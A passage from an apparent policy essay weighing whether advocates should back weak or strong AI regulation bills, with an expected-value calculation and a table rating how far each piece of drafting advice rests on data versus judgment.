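Advocates also have limited time, and campaigning for a bill takes much more of it than endorsing one. Suppose a year of an organization's work could raise the weak bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points or the strong bill's by 3. If the weak bill doesn't affect the strong one, the first campaign is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the second is worth 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. The organization should endorse the weak bill but spend its year on the strong one. If passing the weak bill would also raise the strong bill's chance by 5 points, the two campaigns would be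 equally valuable.

This is close to Dickens's own position, which is to welcome weak rules but work mainly for strong ones. Dickens admits that the arguments are far from definitive and that the answer depends on a person's situation. Voting yes on a finished bill takes a legislator almost no extra time, so the opportunity cost matters much less.

### Advice based on data and advice based on judgment

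Researchers have not measured p0 or p1 for any AI rule. The experiments in which a modest measure reduced support for a carbon tax measured opinions, and a 10-point drop in support is not a 10-point drop in the chance of a law. The data are more useful for some of the drafting choices:

| Advice | Main support | How far it rests on data |
|---|---|---|
| Don't count on later amendments to close large gaps | Studies of how long laws and programs last | Mostly data, though from other fields |
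| Admit a weak rule's limits | The experiment on the energy nudge and the carbon tax | Data, but from one experiment |
| Put expiry dates on concessions, not duties | Referendum data and two sunset clauses | Some data, mostly judgment |
| Let a regulator tighten the threshold | The ozone treaty, with bank capital as a warning | Judgment based on cases |
| Prefer a federal minimum | Chemicals, car emissions and state AI laws | Judgment based on cases |
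| Define reportable incidents broadly | The attack on Hugging Face and the EU incidents | Judgment based on recent failures |
| Accept a weak rule that has no stronger rival and no federal maximum | The decision rule | Judgment about every number in it |
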